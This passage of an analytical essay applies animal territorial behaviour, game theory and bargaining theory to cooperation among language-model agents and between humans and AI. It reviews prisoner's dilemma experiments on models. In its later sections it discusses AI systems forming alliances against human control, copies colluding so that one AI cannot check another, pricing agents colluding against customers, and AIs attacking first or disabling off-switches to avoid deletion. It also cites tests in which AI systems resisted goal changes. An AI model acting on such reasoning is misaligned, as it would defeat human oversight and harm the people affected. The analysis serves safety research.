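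*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 25 models and 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this at the start. The figures below show the percentage of decisions in which each of three models cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Last round |
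|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both retaliated almost every time their partner defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, whatever its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2 percent of the time) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 percent).

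Affonso describes Claude as close to tit for tat with a little forgiveness, and the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges. The difference between 4.5 and 2.8 percent is too small to support much of a contrast. The figures also combine all opponents, including programs that always defect. Defecting against such a program is sensible and doesn't show whether a model would forgive a single lapse by a partner that usually cooperates. If 4.5 percent did measure that kind of forgiveness, a feud between two tit-for-tat players who forgave at that rate would last about 21 retaliations on average, twice the length of the game.

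The overall rates are hard to compare too. The most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one game per pairing. Smaller models such as GPT-5 Nano also played against one another, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from their opponents.

The last-round results are clearer because a partner can't retaliate after the final round. People usually cooperate only 10 to 20 percent of the time by then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as expected if only the threat of retaliation had kept it cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most final rounds, so something besides that threat led it to cooperate. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but accepts that the model may not have reasoned about the game's end.

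### A known partner and a new one

None of these experiments compares a familiar partner with a new one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) comes closest. Five small models played 100 rounds under each of two conditions, with the same payoffs. In one, the model played the same partner throughout and saw a record of every earlier round. In the other, it was told that its partner would keep changing. The paper compares the results with an earlier experiment on people.

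| | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, which resembles a dear enemy effect. The models mostly didn't show this pattern. Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87 percent of the time whether or not its partners changed, and Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more when partners changed.

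However, the two conditions differed in more than whether the partner changed. With changing partners, the model received no record of its partner's past moves, and its partner had no memory. Phi may have cooperated more in that condition because it couldn't see that anyone had defected. Qwen never defected against itself, so its fixed-partner game didn't test how it would respond to a defection. Each model also played only once under each condition. The results therefore can't show whether these models treat familiar partners differently.

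Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six more capable models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In single encounters, all six consistently defected. In one version, the models played the same partner repeatedly, with a random chance of ending after each round. In another, they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past behavior. Tewolde and colleagues report that repetition encourages cooperation, but the benefit shrinks drastically when partners vary. This is better evidence that a lasting relationship matters. But a new partner with a visible record is more like a floater that an owner has watched for weeks than a complete stranger.

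In Tonini and Galke (2025), *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, the models didn't learn who a new opponent was until after the first round, so their first-round choices could show how they treated an unknown partner. Two of the three models cooperated most, overall and in those first rounds, when repeated play was combined with competition between teams. But Tonini and Galke compared types of tournament rather than known and unknown partners, and also changed the models' instructions between tournaments, from earning the highest personal score to helping the team win.

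None of these studies is a clean neighbor-stranger test, but one would be easy to run. A model could play 20 rounds with one partner, then start a new game with either that partner or a new one programmed to make exactly the same moves. If the payoffs and the chance of another round were also the same, any difference in how the model opened the new game would come from familiarity. Researchers could then vary how likely the new partner was to return, which would separate the effect of knowing a partner from that of expecting to meet it again.

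Such a test would have to measure individual decisions as well as averages. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language models can cooperate about as much as groups of people, even though the models respond differently than people do to their neighbors' actions.

### Memory, copies and replacements

Even if a model showed a dear enemy effect in the laboratory, several features of AI systems could stop it from appearing in practice.

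A territorial animal remembers its neighbors, but a language model in these experiments has only the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. If its operator deletes that record, the model can't tell an old partner from a stranger, although the partner may still have a record of the model. Losing the record has the same effect as failing to notice an intrusion, because in both cases nobody retaliates. With the payoffs used earlier and a 90 percent chance of meeting again, tit for tat deters a partner from defecting only if the record survives at least 74 percent of the time.

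Copying makes it hard to punish only the offender. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent and a single copy breaks an agreement. A partner that can't tell the copies apart must either let the offense go or punish all of them, including the 999 that did nothing. Punishing them all may be reasonable if they behave alike, but it can also spread conflict. Some agents in the first Melting Pot stop cooperating with everyone once a partner has defected against them, which sets off a chain of retaliation that ends with all of those agents defecting.

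On the other hand, copies may be able to cooperate without any shared history. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a model in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Let *b* be the chance that if one agent switches from cooperating to defecting, the other switches too. An agent that defects then gets P with probability *b*, because both have defected, and T otherwise. Cooperation is stable if

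R ≥ b × P + (1 − b) × T

which rearranges to

b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the earlier payoffs, *b* must be at least 0.5. The condition is the same as for permanent retaliation, with *b* in place of the continuation probability *w*, so in this model similarity can replace the prospect of meeting again.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, but many language models act as if it were. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the stated similarity was 80 percent, but never at the highest levels.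 Each cooperation rate is based on only ten decisions.

These models responded to claims about similarity, whether or not the claims were true. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to random scores. A similarity score can therefore work like the skylarks' dialect, which researchers also faked.

Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new version may behave very differently under a similar name. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models, but fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini. That drop, by a factor of eight, would be enough to ruin a working relationship. The share of defections slightly less than doubles, from about 50 to 94 percent, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as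 often.

When a bird's neighbor dies and another takes its place, the bird can tell from the new song that it has to start again with a stranger. An AI agent may not detect that its partner has changed. If Singh's results apply, it would detect the change within a few rounds, but it might already have lost something valuable by then.

Finally, programs might be able to read each other's code and check in advance what a partner would do, rather than judging it from past behavior as animals must. For example, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself could safely cooperate with a copy the first time they met. This would make familiarity largely unnecessary, as long as the code a program reads is the code its partner runs. It is less clear how this would work for language models, because nobody can reliably predict their behavior by inspecting the billions of numbers that determine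 it.

No experiment described here tests agents that read each other's code, but two come fairly close. Kundu and colleagues found that models cooperated more consistently when they read their partner's answers and reasoning and judged for themselves how similar the two were. The models tended to conclude that they were very similar, so the result may show that they are easy to convince rather than good at judging similarity. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose complete plan they knew beforehand. Such mediators and binding contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did.

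### When peace among AI systems harms others

In most of these experiments, cooperation counts as success because it affects nobody outside the game. Outside the laboratory, two parties that stop competing may harm others by doing so.

For example, suppose two competing shops sell the same item, which costs them 10 to supply. Each day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or half buy from each if the prices are equal. If both charge 14, each earns 200 a day. If one drops its price to 13, it takes every customer and earns 300 that day. If this starts a lasting price war in which both charge 11, each then earns 50 a day.

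By the earlier formula for permanent retaliation, high prices are stable if the chance of another day's trading is at least (300 − 200)/(300 − 50), or 0.4. Shops that expect to be open tomorrow easily meet that condition. Each shop earns 150 more a day under the truce than it would in a price war, and customers pay all of the difference.

Pricing programs can learn to collude without being programmed to. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning agents settled on high prices. When one agent undercut the others, they punished it, then gradually returned to the high price. The most cooperative animal neighbors retaliate and forgive in much the same way, and among pricing agents this pattern makes collusion more durable. A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't show whether it would be good for society, because a disposition to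 cooperate that helps two agents share a resource could also help them overcharge customers.

Models also don't seem to cooperate mainly out of concern for others. Kundu and colleagues analyzed the reasoning of models that had received similarity scores and found that self-interest was an important consideration throughout, while the welfare of everyone involved rarely came up. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that models mostly justified their decisions by self-interest. Agents that cooperate out of self-interest have no particular reason to protect outsiders.

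Some people worry that AI systems with different goals could form an alliance against humans. A shared threat could be enough to unite them, as with the fiddler crabs that help their neighbors against intruders. Two AI systems might disagree about how to use some resource but both prefer dividing it between themselves to leaving it under human control. If they could also trust each other to keep to the division, they would have a reason to cooperate.

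The experiments partly support this argument. Similar models can cooperate even if they have never interacted, and many AI agents run on the same few models. So people who use one AI system to check another can't assume the two will behave as rivals, especially if they are copies. Tonini and Galke's results also suggest that competition between groups can increase cooperation. But their models played for points in teams the researchers had assigned, and none of these experiments gave models a chance to form an alliance against people.

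Such an alliance may be difficult to maintain. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity produced much less cooperation when there were more than two players, and an alliance could have many more. Members with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the gains and trust each other not to take more later. Developers could replace any member with a version that behaved differently. Any member could also betray the alliance to humans, and the temptation would depend partly on what humans could credibly offer in return.

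## Repeated dealings between humans and AI systems

Legal rights could give AI systems a reason to keep the peace with humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at carrying out long, complex plans. It assumes that some of these systems will be misaligned, with goals that conflict with human ones.

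Under current law, an AI system is property. Its developer may delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to if the system pursues goals of its own. A system that foresees this has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein treat the standoff as a one-time prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs a thousand times those used earlier for neighbors. Each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack, and a side that attacks alone gets 5,000, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects deletion.

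A legal right against deletion might not help either. The AI would work for humans only if this gave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans would prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999.

Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. Courts couldn't enforce a peace treaty between humans and AI, since the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But they could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a party that honors a trade gets 3. A party that cheats gets 5 if nobody enforces the contract, but only 2 if a court makes it pay. Once small trades are safe, each side would lose a continuing income by attacking.

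This proposal reflects a broader view that conflict depends more on institutions than on differing goals. People with incompatible religions and ambitions mostly live together peacefully because laws and markets reward cooperation. An AI that wanted only paperclips could steal them, but buying them might be safer if it could own property. However, human institutions also depend on most judges, police officers and soldiers obeying the rules even when they could gain by breaking them. An AI that obeyed only when it benefited would keep looking for cases where disobeying was better for it, or for ways to change the rules.

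### Why rational rivals fight

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The theory starts from the fact that war destroys value. Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 1. The first side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resource. The first side can then expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and the second (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division leaves an extra *d* to share. With even odds and 20 percent destruction, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4.

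Such a deal always exists if the two sides agree on the odds. If each is too optimistic, there may be none. Suppose the first side puts its own chance of winning at *p₁* and the second side puts the first side's chance at *p₂*. No division satisfies both if

p₁ − p₂ > d / (1 − d)

If a conflict would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are dividing, they can still reach a deal when their estimates of the humans' chance of winning differ by up to 25 percentage points. If humans put that chance at 70 percent and the AI puts it at 40 percent, humans demand at least 56 percent of the total and the AI at least 48 percent, which adds up to 104 percent.

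Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into odds of winning, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Humans may also assume that AI systems will always be docile and so see no need to bargain. The problem resembles the role mistakes that Ydenberg and colleagues thought caused long fights between animals.

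Misjudging a rival's strength has also led to wars between countries. Grossman (2003), in *Fifty-four Forty or Fight!*, suggests that Mexico rejected American proposals to move the border in the 1840s because the American army had recently performed badly in the Second Seminole War. Mexico lost the war that followed and a large part of its territory. In Grossman's model, a state that has improved its weapons may be able to prove it only by using them. An AI could have similar difficulty proving what it can do, because humans would fix any security flaw it showed it could exploit.

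### A rival that is growing stronger

Even if both sides know the odds of winning, they may fight because one of them can't make a believable promise about the future. Suppose humans and an AI dispute one unit of resources today and another, equally valuable, tomorrow. Whoever wins a war today gets both units. For simplicity, war destroys nothing. Humans would win a war today with probability *p₁* and a war tomorrow with probability *p₂*.

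Fighting today is worth 2 × p₁ to humans. If they wait, the most the AI can give them today is the whole unit. Tomorrow the AI has no reason to give them more than p₂, which is what they could expect from fighting then. Humans therefore prefer to fight today if

2 × p₁ > 1 + p₂

| Humans' chance of winning today | Humans' chance of winning tomorrow | Value of fighting today | Most that peace can offer |
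|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If humans' chance of winning will fall from 0.9 to 0.2, they attack. The AI would want to prevent this by promising them 0.8 of tomorrow's unit, but tomorrow it would have no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they call a war fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger a preventive war. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. If humans' chance of winning will fall only from 0.6 to 0.4, the AI can offer them enough today to make waiting worthwhile.

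The destruction that war causes also favors peace. In the first case, humans would do better to wait if war destroyed more than 37.5 percent of what was at stake on both days.

A longer future makes the problem worse. Suppose ten periods remain instead of two, and humans' chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first period and stays there. Fighting at once is worth 6, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so even the milder shift now leads to war. A longer future supports restraint between territorial neighbors, but here it encourages attack because the winner keeps everything from then on.

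In Grossman's model, the winner of a border war holds the territory for only one period, so the prospect of further wars can deter an attack. Grossman notes that if the winner kept the territory for good, future wars couldn't deter anyone, and that in models where victory is permanent, more patient rivals fight harder. A high probability of continued dealings is therefore reassuring only if no single attack can end the relationship.

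Gradual change is much safer than sudden change. If humans' chance of winning starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.04 per period, it reaches 0.24 in the tenth. Fighting at the start is still worth 6, but waiting is now worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.56 = 6.04. Peace is possible, though the AI has to give up almost everything in the first period. Humans end up weaker than in the previous example without ever having a reason to attack. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon that also finds bargaining may prevent war when power shifts continuously.

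Goldstein sees several reasons why AI might improve suddenly. New abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and AI systems may speed up their own development. Humans and AI could try to agree on a limit, but any self-improvement the agreement allowed would also give the AI more power. Agreeing on an off-switch would shift power too, this time toward humans, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

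### Can trade make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can overcome these problems. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and trading continues until someone attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a one-sided attack.

This calculation assumes that later trades are certain to happen and worth as much as early ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If *w* is the chance of another trade after each one, the expected total value is 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is worth 3,000 in total, however long the two sides want it to last. Humans and AI could, however, make millions of trades at once, so the comparison should be between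 the value of all their expected future trade and what an attacker could seize.

The model may also underestimate what an attacker could gain. It fixes the prize at 5,000, while earnings from trade can grow without limit. But a victorious AI could keep producing with the computers it had seized, and would lose only the future income that depended on humans.

The size of that part would depend on what is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 100 to an AI, and repairing a server would take it half an hour. It should be willing to pay a person up to 50 for the repair, even if the person takes all day. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can make trade worthwhile even when one side is better at everything. But if the AI could use the energy that keeps the person alive to do work worth 60, it would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that their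 argument fails if the AI is mainly short of something humans need to survive.

Trade doesn't automatically remove the danger of a preventive war either, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that it does. In the earlier two-day example, humans' chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.2. If trade raises the value available each day from 1 to 1.5, humans could get up to 1.5 today. If the AI keeps all of tomorrow's gains from trade, humans get only 0.2 then, for a total of 1.7, which is less than the 1.8 they could expect from fighting. If they get half of tomorrow's gains, the total is 1.95 and peace is better. So humans need some reason to believe that a much stronger AI will still share the gains.

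There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both cases involved only people, and neither side was likely to become many times more capable within a few years.

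Even when trade is worth more than war, peace depends on each side believing that the other sees it that way. If each expects an attack, attacking is still the best response. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights could help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

Rights could also make a later war more dangerous, because an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems with rights should also have duties, such as reporting how they use computing power and not improving themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation could help an AI gain power, since many violations would do no immediate harm.

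### Enforcement, defenses and binding promises

Courts can enforce these duties only while they are more powerful than the AI systems that appear before them. After that, peace would have to depend on defenses or on promises that an AI could not break.

Grossman's model helps to show what defenses can do. Let φ be one side's chance of winning if both arm, and let *v* measure how much the next period matters compared with the present one, after allowing for growth. The two sides can safely leave a border undefended only if

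v ≥ 1 / (1 + 2φ(1 − φ))

Equally matched sides need a value of at least 0.67. The minimum rises to 0.85 if one side would win 90 percent of the time, and to 0.98 if it would win 99 percent. The stronger side has little to fear from future wars, so it will leave the weaker side alone only if it cares a great deal about the future.

Defenses may stabilize a border that would otherwise be unstable. If the sides are equal and *v* is 0.5, they can keep the peace by spending about 6 percent of the territory's value on defenses, whereas preparing for war would use up half of it. Salib and Goldstein suggest similar deterrents against AI. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. So would a system that crippled advanced chip production if humans came under attack, which could hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. But an AI planning an attack would try to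 disable these systems first, and one that went off by accident could start a conflict.

Advanced AI systems might be unusually good at making binding promises. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of posts about conflict between AGIs on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that one AI could let another inspect copies of it, or that the two could build a new AI to carry out their treaty. In the two-day example, if an AI could bind itself to hand over 0.8 tomorrow, humans would have no reason to attack today.

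Clifton doubts that this would prevent every conflict. Building such safeguards takes time, and an AI that paused to build them might fall behind its rivals. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make reliable commitments. More credible commitments also make threats more credible, and two sides could bind themselves to incompatible demands before either knew of the other's commitment.

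An AI can't inspect a copy of a human government to check whether it will keep its promises. Even if humans could verify the AI's promise, the AI would have to rely on laws that a later government could repeal. Private companies and rival countries might not honor the agreement.

Commenters on an online summary of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that humans and AIs would form two unified sides. Goldstein replied that a single AI, or a group acting together, would only need enough power to compete with human states. If power stayed divided, outsiders could help enforce agreements, as long as they didn't join the stronger side. Another commenter compared dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Bargaining theory would be of little use in that case, because it assumes both sides respond to incentives.

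### Do the conditions for restraint between neighbors hold?

Every explanation for the dear enemy effect depends on conditions that may not hold between humans and AI. The table compares the present with a future in which AI systems are far more capable than people.

| Reason for restraint | What it requires | Today | With a large capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threat | The other side already has most of what it wants | Doubtful, because AI systems own nothing | Fails if an AI always wants more |
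| Settled knowledge | Both sides know who would win | Partly met, but new models keep changing the odds | Met, but leaves humans with little |
| Retaliation | Each side can detect and punish a breach, and they will meet again | Humans can punish AI systems, but not the reverse | Fails if humans can't punish or one attack is final |
| A neighbor's value | Replacing the other side would be a loss | AI systems need humans, but humans can replace a model | Holds only while humans remain useful |

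An AI that owns nothing is more like a floater, an animal without a territory, than a neighbor, so property rights might make it less of a threat. However, this works only if some amount of property would satisfy the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and could always use another computer. Such an AI resembles a neighbor on a feeding territory, where the dear enemy effect tends to be absent. The problem would be worse if the AI were far more capable than humans, because it would be more likely to succeed in taking what it wanted.

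Humans have a lot of experience with AI systems, but it may not help them predict who would win a conflict. Goldstein points out that AI systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike the ones developers tested. Each new model may also change the odds of either side winning.

A very large gap in power could prevent war without protecting humans. Suppose an AI would win 99 percent of the time and war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources. Both sides should still prefer a deal to war, but the deal would give humans between 1 and 2 percent of the total. Similarly, a weak animal that gives way to a strong one avoids a fight but may still lose its territory.

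Neighboring animals can retaliate against each other, but developers currently hold most of the power over their AI models. A developer can retrain or delete a model, while the model has no lawful way to punish a developer that breaks a promise, so the relationship is closer to control than to a truce. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to challenge that control, although their example is GPT-4, an old model, and they also cite tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. Goldstein adds that tit for tat requires each side to be able to respond in kind, which is difficult when humans have cities and civilians and AI systems may have neither.

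Deletion is also a poor form of retaliation because it ends the relationship. An AI that expects deletion for a small offense has nothing more to lose by committing a large one. A fine would be milder, but an AI can pay one only if it can own something. If AI systems became much stronger than humans, even fines would stop working because, as in the chimpanzee raids, a successful attack could leave the victim unable to retaliate.

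The last condition, that each side benefits from keeping the other, is also one-sided at present. AI systems depend on people to make chips, supply electricity and maintain data centers. People benefit from AI too, but they rarely have much reason to keep a particular model. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a company would gladly replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. Unlike a territory owner's new neighbor, a developer's new model is often an improvement, which makes the loss from replacement (*N* in the earlier formula) negative.

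If AI systems were far more capable than people, peace would depend on whether they still had a use for people. Salib and Goldstein compare this situation to the relationship between large predatory fish and the small cleaner fish that enter their mouths to feed on debris. The cleaner couldn't win a fight or punish an attack, but it is safe because the predator benefits from being cleaned. This may be a better model for peace between very unequal parties than the truce between territorial neighbors, but it would protect humans only as long as AI systems couldn't do the work humans did for them more efficiently themselves.
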